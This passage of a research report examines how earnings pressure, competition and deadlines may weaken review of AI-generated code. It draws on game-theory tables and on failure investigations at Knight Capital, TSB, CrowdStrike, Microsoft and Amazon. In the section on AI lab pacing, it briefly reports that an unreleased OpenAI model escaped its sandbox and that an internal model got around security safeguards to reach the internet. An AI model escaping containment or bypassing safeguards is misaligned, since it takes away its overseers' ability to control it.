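Opposition to the SEC's proposal has been unusually strong. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported warnings from the CFA Institute and other professional bodies that the change would widen gaps in what investors know. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly claims in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that more than 200,000 people commented and that 99% were against. Those are the group's own figures, but Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, also describes the opposition as the largest any federal rule proposal has produced. The rule was still a proposal in late November, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the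 SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms.

Quarterly pressure may persist even if the SEC adopts the rule. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) predicts that many companies that switch will keep publishing important financial information every quarter, at least at first. Analysts could then go on forecasting quarterly profits, and executives could still try to meet the forecasts. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022) reports that some scholars see forecasts as the real source of the trouble. One of them, James Park, would require companies to publish their own projections and assumptions, in the hope that investors would react less to small surprises.

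The SEC's proposal probably wouldn't do much to protect code review. Companies that wanted to escape quarterly forecasts would have to stop giving investors quarterly numbers, and judging by the British experience, few would.

### From research budgets to code review

None of the studies of earnings pressure discussed here measured code review, and there may be no direct study of how the two are related. The claim that this pressure weakens review is therefore an inference, and some of its steps are better supported than others.

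The strongest step in the argument is that investors cannot see code review. Firms usually report engineers' pay as part of a large research and development total, whether the engineers spend their time reviewing code or writing it. Accounts don't list review hours separately, so an investor could not tell whether a firm had halved them. This makes review a good example of what Stein means by invisible investment.

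The weakest step in the argument is the claim that cutting review raises the quarter's earnings. An engineer who skips a review receives the same salary. The company saves money only if it employs fewer engineers, and it earns more only if faster releases bring in revenue. Advertising is much easier to cut in the last three weeks of a quarter. If earnings pressure affects review, it probably does so through annual budgets and hiring freezes, after which managers ask the remaining engineers to deliver the same amount of software.

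AI gives companies a reason to set such budgets, because they have told investors to expect savings from it. On Amazon's earnings call in October 2024, chief executive Andy Jassy said that an AI tool had saved $260 million and 4,500 years of developers' work in updating old programs. On Alphabet's call the same week, Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code and that engineers reviewed it. These statements show that executives offer investors AI-assisted coding as evidence of efficiency, but they don't show that anyone cut review.

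A promise of this kind can reduce the time available for review even if the company never mentions review. Suppose a company employs 1,000 developers at $200,000 each, who each spend 30 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it. AI then halves the time needed for writing. The company wants the same number of changes as before, and its finance chief has to decide how large a saving to announce.

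| | Before AI | AI, with review kept | AI, with "doubled productivity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,000 | 625 | 500 |
| Hours of writing per week | 30,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Hours of review per week | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Annual saving | – | $75 million | $100 million |

The last column matches a claim that AI has doubled productivity, but each change gets half as much review. For a company with 100 million shares, the difference of $25 million a year is about 6 cents a share each quarter, before tax. That is a lot because, according to Graham and colleagues, investors may suspect hidden problems at a company that cannot find even one or two cents to meet its target.

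Stein's trap could also apply here. Investors want to know which companies use AI well, and they may judge this by the size of the announced savings. A company that announces $75 million in savings because it kept its reviews looks worse at using AI than a competitor that announces $100 million. Investors may suspect that some companies are cutting back on reviews, but they cannot tell which. An honest finance chief who expects investors to discount every announcement has less reason to announce a smaller figure.

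Several things could weaken this argument. A serious outage can lower the share price within days, which gives executives a reason to protect review of their riskiest code. Some of the 5,000 lost hours may have been spent on changes that did not need a human reader, or an AI reviewer may be able to replace those hours. Engineers may also keep reviewing carefully and miss their deadlines instead, which would delay the promised savings.

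Researchers could test this inference with firms' existing code-hosting logs, which show when people opened, commented on and approved each change. If earnings pressure matters, companies close to their forecasts should have shorter reviews or lower human review coverage than similar companies well above or below theirs. The gap should also widen when a large block of the chief executive's shares is about to vest. Finding no difference would suggest that the pressure on reviewers comes mainly from inside the firm.

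### Why private firms need a different explanation

Many software companies have no public share price and no analysts forecasting their profits. Graham and colleagues surveyed 46 private firms, which often gave different reasons than public firms for meeting earnings targets. Only 39% of the private firms said meeting the targets helped their share price, compared with 82% of public firms. But 70% said it helped them avoid breaking loan conditions, compared with 27% of public firms, and 63% said it helped employees earn bonuses, compared with 40% of public firms.

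Yet about 86% of the private firms said they might reduce discretionary spending to meet a target. That was slightly more than the public firms, though too few firms answered for the difference to mean much. This suggests that much of the willingness to cut would exist without pressure from the stock market. A lender who can call in a loan after one bad year may put as much pressure on a firm as an analyst does.

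Start-ups that depend on venture capital may need to raise money within a year or two, which in Stein's model has the same effect as planning to sell shares. But venture investors can ask for internal figures that public shareholders never see, and Stein suggests that well-informed funders reduce the need to impress the market. A start-up's current earnings are also a poor guide to its future, so its investors are more likely to look at how fast it gains customers and releases features. A founder under that pressure would cut review to save time rather than money, especially if a rival seemed likely to release the same feature first.

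## How competition between firms affects checking

If a founder cuts review to release a feature before a rival, the rival may do the same. If both do, neither gets ahead and both sell less reliable software. Whether competition pushes firms into this position depends on what customers want and what they can see.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell checkout software to online shops. They release features at the same pace and earn $5 million each a year. A firm that cuts human review releases sooner, and if its rival keeps reviewing, the faster firm wins customers worth $2 million from it. The faults that get through cost the firm $1 million in repairs and refunds, even after subtracting the reviewers' time it saves. Buyers cannot tell before they buy which firm reviews its code. Each firm's profit then depends on both choices:

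| | Rival keeps review | Rival cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | $5 million | $3 million |
| Firm cuts review | $6 million | $4 million |

A firm earns $1 million more by cutting its reviews, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut them and earn $4 million each, although each would have earned $5 million if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Stein described between managers and investors.

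Let *g* be the profit a firm takes from a slower rival and *c* the net cost of the extra faults. Both firms cut, and both end up worse off, when:

0 < c < g

If *c* is larger than *g*, the faults cost more than the new customers are worth, and neither firm cuts review. If *c* is negative, review costs the firms more than it saves them, so both gain by dropping it. Their customers may still be worse off, because *c* includes only the harm that the firm pays for.

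AI coding tools probably raise *g*. If a feature takes four weeks to write and one to review, skipping the review saves a fifth of the time. Once AI cuts the writing to one week, skipping the review saves half the time.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In the basic game, a firm gains $1 million (*g* − *c*) by cutting review, so it will change its decision if cutting also costs it more than that. The next table shows three ways this could happen, with profits in millions of dollars.

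| Version of the game | Both keep review | Firm that cuts alone | Firm that keeps review alone | Both cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Both cut |
| Buyers can see who reviews | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Both keep |
| Customers leave a year later | 5 | 4.64 | 4.36 | 4 | Both keep |
| Both firms face a penalty for cutting | 5 | 4.75 | 3 | 2.75 | Both keep |

In the version with visible quality, buyers who prefer the careful firm bring it $2 million, which cancels the advantage of speed.

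Repeat customers can have a similar effect even if they learn about quality only by using the software. In the table's scenario, customers worth $1.5 million leave a firm that cut review for one that didn't, a year after buying. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of that loss is $1.36 million. If the faults took five years to surface, it would be $0.93 million, and both firms would cut review again.

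The penalty in the last row is a $5 million fine with a 25% chance of detection, or $1.25 million on average. With a 10% chance, the average falls to $0.5 million and the rule fails. If the rule applied to only one firm, that firm would be left with $3 million if it obeyed. Each firm could gain by breaking a promise to the other, so a promise alone would not be enough unless each could see what the other was doing and respond the next year.

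### Car owners who wanted a lenient test

Some customers prefer leniency, although all of these versions assume that they prefer careful work. New York State leaves emissions testing to licensed private stations, most of which also repair cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

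About 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, equivalent to passing one in 100 cars that should have failed. Adjusting for things like the car's age, mileage and model raised the estimate to 0.09 points. The average effect is small, but the effect of the first rival was about three times as large.

The best evidence that competition caused the leniency is that it had no effect where none was expected. Stations that tested only their own fleets, such as a police department's, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

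The effect of competition also depended on the car's age. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets some of its self-checks until someone has driven it far enough. Cars up to model year 2000 could take the test with two self-checks unfinished, while newer cars could have only one, so the older cars were easier to manipulate. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates rather than observing cheating, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these patterns.

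New stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. But new stations with no rivals nearby were almost a percentage point stricter than established ones, so being new made stations careless only when they also had to compete for customers.

### Software customers who wanted a patch

Competition seems to have improved quality in a study of security flaws. Flaws differ in how many vendors' products they affect. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used this variation to estimate how competition affects how quickly vendors release a patch to repair a flaw. Vendors patched faster when more of their direct rivals shared the flaw. Vendors in other markets that shared the flaw also had an effect. One likely reason is that the first patch draws attention to the flaw, which makes every other affected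 vendor look slow.

*Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) describes a model in which the firm that offers customers greater value releases its product earlier, with more bugs, and then invests more in patching. Competition may therefore reward repairs after release without protecting the checks before it. A vendor can patch quickly without reviewing carefully, and one in a hurry might even skip reviewing the patch. Customers may accept this if the bugs are minor and they get the software sooner.

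More competition does not always speed up patching. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. Between 2009 and 2018, browser makers released security patches faster when the market was more concentrated.

Evidence from other industries is more favorable to competition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that engaged in misconduct did worse in their product markets afterward, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. This resembles the game with repeat customers, who can punish a careless firm only if they can switch to another. The research also suggests that competition for customers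 can affect safety differently from pressure to meet an earnings forecast, which was associated with more injuries.

Competition gave customers in both markets more of what they wanted and could observe, which explains most of the difference between the emissions tests and the security patches. Car owners wanted a pass and knew immediately whether they had it, while other people breathed the exhaust. Software customers wanted vulnerabilities patched and could see whether a patch had arrived.

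Buyers want reliable software, but while they can see new features arrive, they usually can't see whether anyone read the code. Competition should therefore push firms that use AI coding tools to release faster, fix problems quickly, and protect review less. This is a prediction, as there seems to be no study of whether firms with more rivals review less of their AI-generated code.

A firm might escape this pressure by specializing. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) found that markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants with niche strategies. A software firm could, for example, sell to hospitals that will pay extra for careful checking, provided the hospitals can verify that the checking was done.

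### Which buyers can observe code review

A large buyer, such as a bank, can require the seller to answer questions about review as a condition of the contract. The usual sources of information are all incomplete.

| Source | What a buyer can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Whether the vendor says that someone approves every change | Whether the answer is true, and how closely anyone read the code |
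| Certification or outside audit | Whether the vendor has a review rule and, in some audits, whether a sample of changes followed it | Whether reviewers understood what they approved |
| Outage record | How often the service failed | Hidden defects, and errors that don't stop the service, such as wrong tax calculations |
| Public review log | Who approved each change and what they wrote | How much attention a silent approval involved |

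Open-source projects usually publish their review logs, so researchers could measure review coverage there without asking permission. Commercial vendors rarely publish theirs. A customer such as an online gift card shop has too little bargaining power to demand much from a vendor, and the shop's own customers see even less of how the vendor reviews its code. People whose data a vendor holds may never have chosen that vendor, but poor review can harm them, much as a car that should have failed its emissions test harms the people who breathe its exhaust.

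AI reviewers make even an honest answer harder to interpret. If a questionnaire had asked only what share of changes were "reviewed", the company with the doubling target could truthfully have answered at least 84% by April 2026, and the buyer would probably not have noticed that people were reading much less. Buyers should ask for separate figures on human and automated coverage, for both this year and last.

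### When faster research is the prize

Companies that develop AI models have an additional reason to hurry, because they use AI-generated code in the research that produces their next models, and a better model can speed up later research. Much of this code never reaches a customer, so no buyer has a reason to ask who reviewed it.

Suppose two developers each need ten weeks for a round of research, and one saves a week per round by checking less. In a year it completes about 5.8 rounds instead of 5.2, which puts it almost six weeks ahead. But a bug in one of its experiments can produce a false result and waste months of its own work. Reviewing research code could therefore be worth the time even if no outsider ever sees the code.

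AI developers have described the competitive pressure themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make AI's risks more acute. He also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but also proposes shared safety standards.

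Some precautions are much easier for a company to take alone than others. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for other companies, but his proposed limits on the rate of progress would require the industry to coordinate. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Antitrust law makes a shared limit on speed harder to arrange, and Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expresses doubt that all the leading developers can easily agree on a method.

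Amodei also argues that companies can compete to be more careful, in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, sought-after researchers act like buyers who can see quality, and may be better placed than customers to find out how a company checks its code. But this is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and it doesn't show that recruits ask about code review.

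In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

The executives' statements are good evidence that AI developers feel pressure to build models quickly. They are much weaker evidence about code review, because a company can speed up by buying more computers or running more experiments while keeping its review rules. Anthropic has attributed its review bottleneck to how fast AI writes code, not to competition. The idea that rivalry has led AI developers to review less of their code is still a prediction.

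### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that more than 100 technical employees were also moving from teams that advance the company's models to alignment projects.

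*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. The wait gives up some of the research speed that makes it valuable to be ahead of competitors.

In the basic two-firm game, neither firm would accept such a delay alone. But firms in that game care only about profit, and Anthropic's leaders may care about other things. They may also think that a stolen or badly behaved model would hurt the company more than losing six weeks of progress, in which case delaying would be in its own interest.

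OpenAI had slowed down earlier in the year in response to specific events. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Lotz describes a delay in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Altman accepted that putting more emphasis on safety would have drawbacks but said it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it the more unusual decision, because a company that has just had an incident has fresh evidence of the harm carelessness can do.

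It is hard to know how much the delay hurt Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders would need to see the company's original schedule to settle this. The announcement could also help Anthropic with recruits, customers and lawmakers, which would offset some of the harm.

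If Anthropic delayed for the reasons it gave, a leading developer will sometimes give up time even when no rule makes its rivals do the same. Those reasons were model security and alignment, so the delay does not show that Anthropic's engineers have more time to read AI-generated code. Anthropic was also among the leaders when it made the decision. A second delay after a rival had overtaken it would be stronger evidence that it can resist competitive pressure.

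## What software failure investigations show about missing checks

If deadlines, budgets and competition lead firms to drop checks, investigations of the resulting failures should sometimes reveal those pressures. Companies usually investigate their own failures and write postmortems, which describe what went wrong, why, and what changed afterward. Regulators also investigate serious failures at banks and brokerages.

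Detailed records of the failures at Knight Capital in 2012, TSB in 2018 and CrowdStrike in 2024 provide evidence about how checks go missing. They are not evidence about AI, because the Knight and TSB failures happened before AI models wrote commercial software, and CrowdStrike traced its failure to ordinary mistakes in code and testing.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing software began making unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

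Power Peg sent out a customer's order in smaller pieces and used a counter to determine when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but nobody was using it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one.

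When the market opened, the setting switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Knight did not require a second technician to check that the code had been copied to all eight servers. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have averted the loss. Comparing the servers might have taken a few minutes, and Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

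Knight lacked other checks. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read such messages and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop the trading.

The SEC did not say why Knight lacked the double-check, though its findings contain some clues. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for releasing code, so the firm knew how to write them. When Knight assessed its controls in 2011, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, so the assessment was unlikely to reveal a missing one. Knight's engineers may have been rushed, because the SEC had approved the exchange's program only four weeks before it began, but the SEC did not find that they were. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case,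 according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

### TSB's test of one data center

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built TSB a new platform. TSB moved its customers to the platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not use their accounts. QA Financial reports that about 1.9 million customers were shut out and that the failure eventually cost TSB £330 million.

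The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, shows how the schedule affected testing. TSB originally planned to move in November 2017, a date it later admitted was "based on very little information". When it could not meet that date, it publicly promised to move in early 2018. Its board did not approve a new plan until almost a month after that promise.

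Outside consultants had warned that, at the current rate, testing whether the platform's functions worked would take until May 2018, or until late February if TSB ran fewer tests. Under the new plan, most of this testing would finish by the end of 2017. It ended in April 2018, and only because TSB postponed some functions. TSB had also planned a separate phase of regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to see whether newer code has broken anything. It ran out of time for that phase but repeated some tests during other work.

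The most damaging omission was a joint test of the platform's two data centers, which were meant to share customers between them. TSB had planned to test both together under a heavy load, but SABIS proposed testing only one because the full test would have put cash machines out of service for three or four hours. TSB's technology staff agreed informally, without recording the decision or telling senior managers.

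They reasoned that if one data center could handle the load, two would handle it easily. But the fault was in how the two worked together. After a customer logged in through one data center, the next request sometimes went to the other, which had no record of the login. The customer then saw a message such as "your session has expired".

A 65-page test report, finished the day before the board met to decide whether to proceed, mentioned that the tests had used only one data center. It presented this as good news, since the live system would have twice the capacity. The two-page summary that executives relied on mentioned no risk from testing only one data center.

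Accounts differ on who was responsible. According to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, said that if the later findings were right, SABIS had "rolled the dice" and the board had never heard about it. The Prudential Regulation Authority agreed that nobody had escalated the decision, but found that TSB had accepted SABIS's proposal. In a later case against TSB's chief information officer, the regulator found that he had relied too heavily on a letter in which SABIS confirmed it was ready (*Final Notice*, 2023). Parts of the letter described what SABIS expected to happen rather than work it had finished.

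Of the three cases, TSB's has the clearest evidence of organizational pressure. On February 23, 2018, Sabadell told investors that the move would happen on April 21. Five days later, TSB's testing committee was still insisting on a joint test of both data centers, but TSB soon agreed to drop it. The public date may have made any delay harder to accept, but the recorded reason for dropping the test was to keep the cash machines running. TSB also said throughout that it would not move until it was ready.

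### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On July 19, 2024, it released a small update to help the software recognize new kinds of attack, and Windows computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the template for this kind of update had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm because every update had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. Then one update required a specific value there, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist.

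Several checks could have caught the mistake. An automatic validator checked the update, but it was also built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field. The software lacked a bounds check, a basic safeguard that stops a program from reading past the end of a list.

CrowdStrike also had no staged rollout for these smaller updates. It released new versions of its main software to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. But it sent the smaller updates straight to customers so that it could respond quickly to new threats. That was reasonable, since delay can leave customers exposed, but the crash happened so soon after the update arrived that running it for even an hour on CrowdStrike's own computers would probably have revealed the problem.

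According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update because it had tested the template in March, trusted the validator, and had already released four such updates without trouble.

### What the missing checks have in common

| Failure | Missing check | Evidence about why |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A second person confirming that all eight servers had the new code | No motive established; the team had no written procedure |
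| TSB | A test of both data centers together | It would have interrupted cash machines, and the staff who dropped it saw no risk |
| TSB | A separate phase of regression testing | TSB ran out of time |
| CrowdStrike | A staged rollout of the update | Trust in the validator and in earlier updates |

TSB's deadline is the closest match to the pressures that may affect code review. The other evidence mostly concerns people who did not realize a check was needed. The investigators did not find that anyone had dropped a check to meet an earnings forecast or beat a rival.

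None of the missing checks in the table was an ordinary code review. A careful reader of the code might have noticed the mismatch between 20 and 21, or asked in 2005 what would happen to Power Peg without its counter. But the investigators did not report whether anyone had reviewed that code, so these cases are stronger evidence for independent checks in general than for human code review.

### How an exception becomes routine

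The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster, which killed all seven crew members, and described a process that may explain some of this. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers had found such damage after earlier flights. Because those flights had returned safely, NASA and its contractor gradually came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk. The seals failed when Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning.

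Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the managers' idea of what was normal had shifted through a series of small decisions, each of which seemed reasonable given the one before. In her account, they had not knowingly broken the rules to save time.

The same could happen at the online shop. Suppose it requires two people to read every change to the checkout code. One Friday before Christmas only one reviewer is available, so a change goes out after a single review, and nothing goes wrong. The next exception is easier to allow, and by spring one reviewer is normal. In the summer a busy team starts merging changes without any review. The step seems small because the team compares it with the single review it is used to, not with the original two.

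Suppose that the shop makes 50 such changes a year, that 4% contain a serious fault, and that each reviewer independently catches half of the faults:

| Practice | Serious faults that get through in a year |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.5 |
| One reviewer | 1 |
| No reviewer | 2 |

Each step doubles the risk, but the team would struggle to tell one fault every two years from one a year, especially if the faults took months to surface. Its safety margin could therefore shrink a lot before anyone had a reason to object.

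A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it seems. If *n* releases have gone well, a common estimate of the highest failure rate that is still plausible is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At this rate, a run of *n* successes would happen only 5% of the time.

| Releases without trouble | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

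CrowdStrike's four successful updates would therefore have been weak evidence of its safety even if they had been fair tests. They did not test for this fault, because none of them used the 21st field.

TSB's history also fits Vaughan's account fairly well. Some services moved to the new platform early and had problems. TSB treated these as expected dips in service that would go away as the platform matured. It then departed from three of the 15 principles it had adopted to keep the project safe. According to Tech Monitor, the later investigation also found that load targets were lowered after tests fell short of them.

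Knight fits less well, because its order-routing team had no rule to depart from. But its staff had become used to ignoring automated emails. After an earlier error cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

This idea is easy to overuse. A firm that drops a useless check also sees no harm afterward, and it is right to make the change permanent. The difference is whether anyone has tested the new practice in conditions where the old check would have mattered. At the company with the doubling target, human review coverage fell sharply, but the share of changes reverted did not rise. Its managers could easily take the steady revert rate as a reason to cut review further, but they could not tell from that rate alone whether they would be right.

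### Microsoft's defect that waited for months

The Microsoft outage of November 12, 2026, shows that a software change can appear sound for months before it causes a failure. The outage disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services, and users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, summarizes the explanation a Microsoft executive gave four days later, which traced the outage to a defect in a change the company had begun releasing in July. Microsoft has ruled out AI agents as a cause.

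The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then traffic increased while server capacity was reduced, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding. Endicott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a system meant to contain the damage also failed.

Microsoft's tests missed the defect because its labs did not reproduce the traffic and hardware of the real service. According to Spiker, newer machines with more processing cores were affected most, but the tests had concentrated on weaker machines. TSB and CrowdStrike had also tested under conditions that differed from live use in the one respect that mattered. Microsoft's explanation does not show that anyone skipped a test to save time.

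The delay also matters for research on AI-generated code. Microsoft's change caused its outage more than 100 days after the release began, so Kraishan's 90-day study would have counted it as a success.

### Amazon's outages and the 90-day rules

Amazon's retail outages of March 2026 are more closely related to AI-generated code, but there is much less public evidence about them. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week. During one of them, customers could not see product details or complete purchases for about six hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon attributed that disruption to an erroneous code deployment.

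The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an engineering meeting about the outages. Futurism reports that the note described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" and listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors. But Roytburg reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was gone from the note by the time of the meeting. Business Insider separately obtained documents about new rules for critical systems.

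Amazon published a reply disputing much of the coverage. The two accounts compare as follows:

| Subject | Internal documents, as reported | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Part played by AI | AI-assisted changes were part of a trend | One incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| What went wrong | Safeguards for new uses of AI were not fully established | An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki |
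| New rules | Two reviews for changes to about 335 critical systems | No new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted, even if the AI wrote none of the code. The new rules apply to certain systems regardless of who or what wrote the change, so Amazon could introduce them without adding a rule specifically for people who use AI.

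Neither account is fully reliable. A briefing note written soon after an outage may contain guesses that later prove wrong, which would be a good reason to delete them. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it also has a commercial reason to play down the part AI played. The public record does not show that AI-written code caused any of the outages.

Several Amazon engineers said that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle each day, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon denied that the cuts had caused more outages. If the engineers were right, the staff shortage may have mattered more than the tools they used.

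The new rules, part of a 90-day "code safety reset", covered about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as those for ordering and payment. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company wanted to add "controlled friction" while it worked on longer-term safeguards.

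This rule deliberately shifts reviewers' time toward the code that can do the most damage. It may not require much extra time. If 335 systems each received 10 changes a week, and the rule added one 30-minute review to each change, reviewers would spend an extra 1,675 hours a week, or the working time of about 42 engineers. These figures are invented, but they show why a firm might manage two careful reviews for a few hundred systems even if it could not do so for all its code.

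Amazon had responded similarly to an earlier incident. In December 2025, a service in its cloud business, AWS, had an interruption that the Financial Times linked to an AI coding tool. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI, and described the impact as small, but its new safeguards included mandatory peer review before anyone could get access to live systems. Both times, Amazon, which strongly encourages AI use, added human checks after something had visibly gone wrong.

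The 90 days would have ended around June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it kept the two-review rule or whether outages declined. Even a decline would be hard to attribute to the rules, because they followed an unusually bad week and the next few months would probably have been better anyway. A fairer test would compare the 335 systems with similar ones that the rules did not cover.

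### What investigations of failures cannot establish

Investigators know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. TSB (2019) objected to parts of a report that its board had commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May. The bank said the evidence before the board had "signalled readiness", including a trial with more than 1,600 employees and nine successful rehearsals and early moves.

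The objection has some merit, since most large projects have unfinished tests and emails raising concerns. But the bank's board could have asked for more of the evidence. According to QA Financial, Slaughter and May found that the new system had more than 2,000 defects when it went live and that the board had heard about only 800. Computer Weekly reports another finding, that the board had not taken independent advice on the project as a whole. Seven months before the failure, the consultants had also warned about the pace of testing, so their warning did not depend on hindsight.

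It is also hard to know whether a missing check would have worked. The test TSB missed was not designed to inspect how the data centers were set up, so the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote only that the bank had lost an opportunity to "potentially identify" some of the faults. Knight and CrowdStrike each lacked several checks, any one of which might have prevented the damage, so an investigator can make a plausible case for almost any of them.

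Companies and regulators also consider the legal consequences of what they write. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. TSB's regulators fined it £48.65 million in total and gave it a 30% discount for settling. A company that expects claims from customers has little reason to write that it skipped a check to save money. Regulators look mainly for broken rules, and the SEC could show that Knight lacked adequate controls without finding out why. The lack of a stated motive in these documents is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

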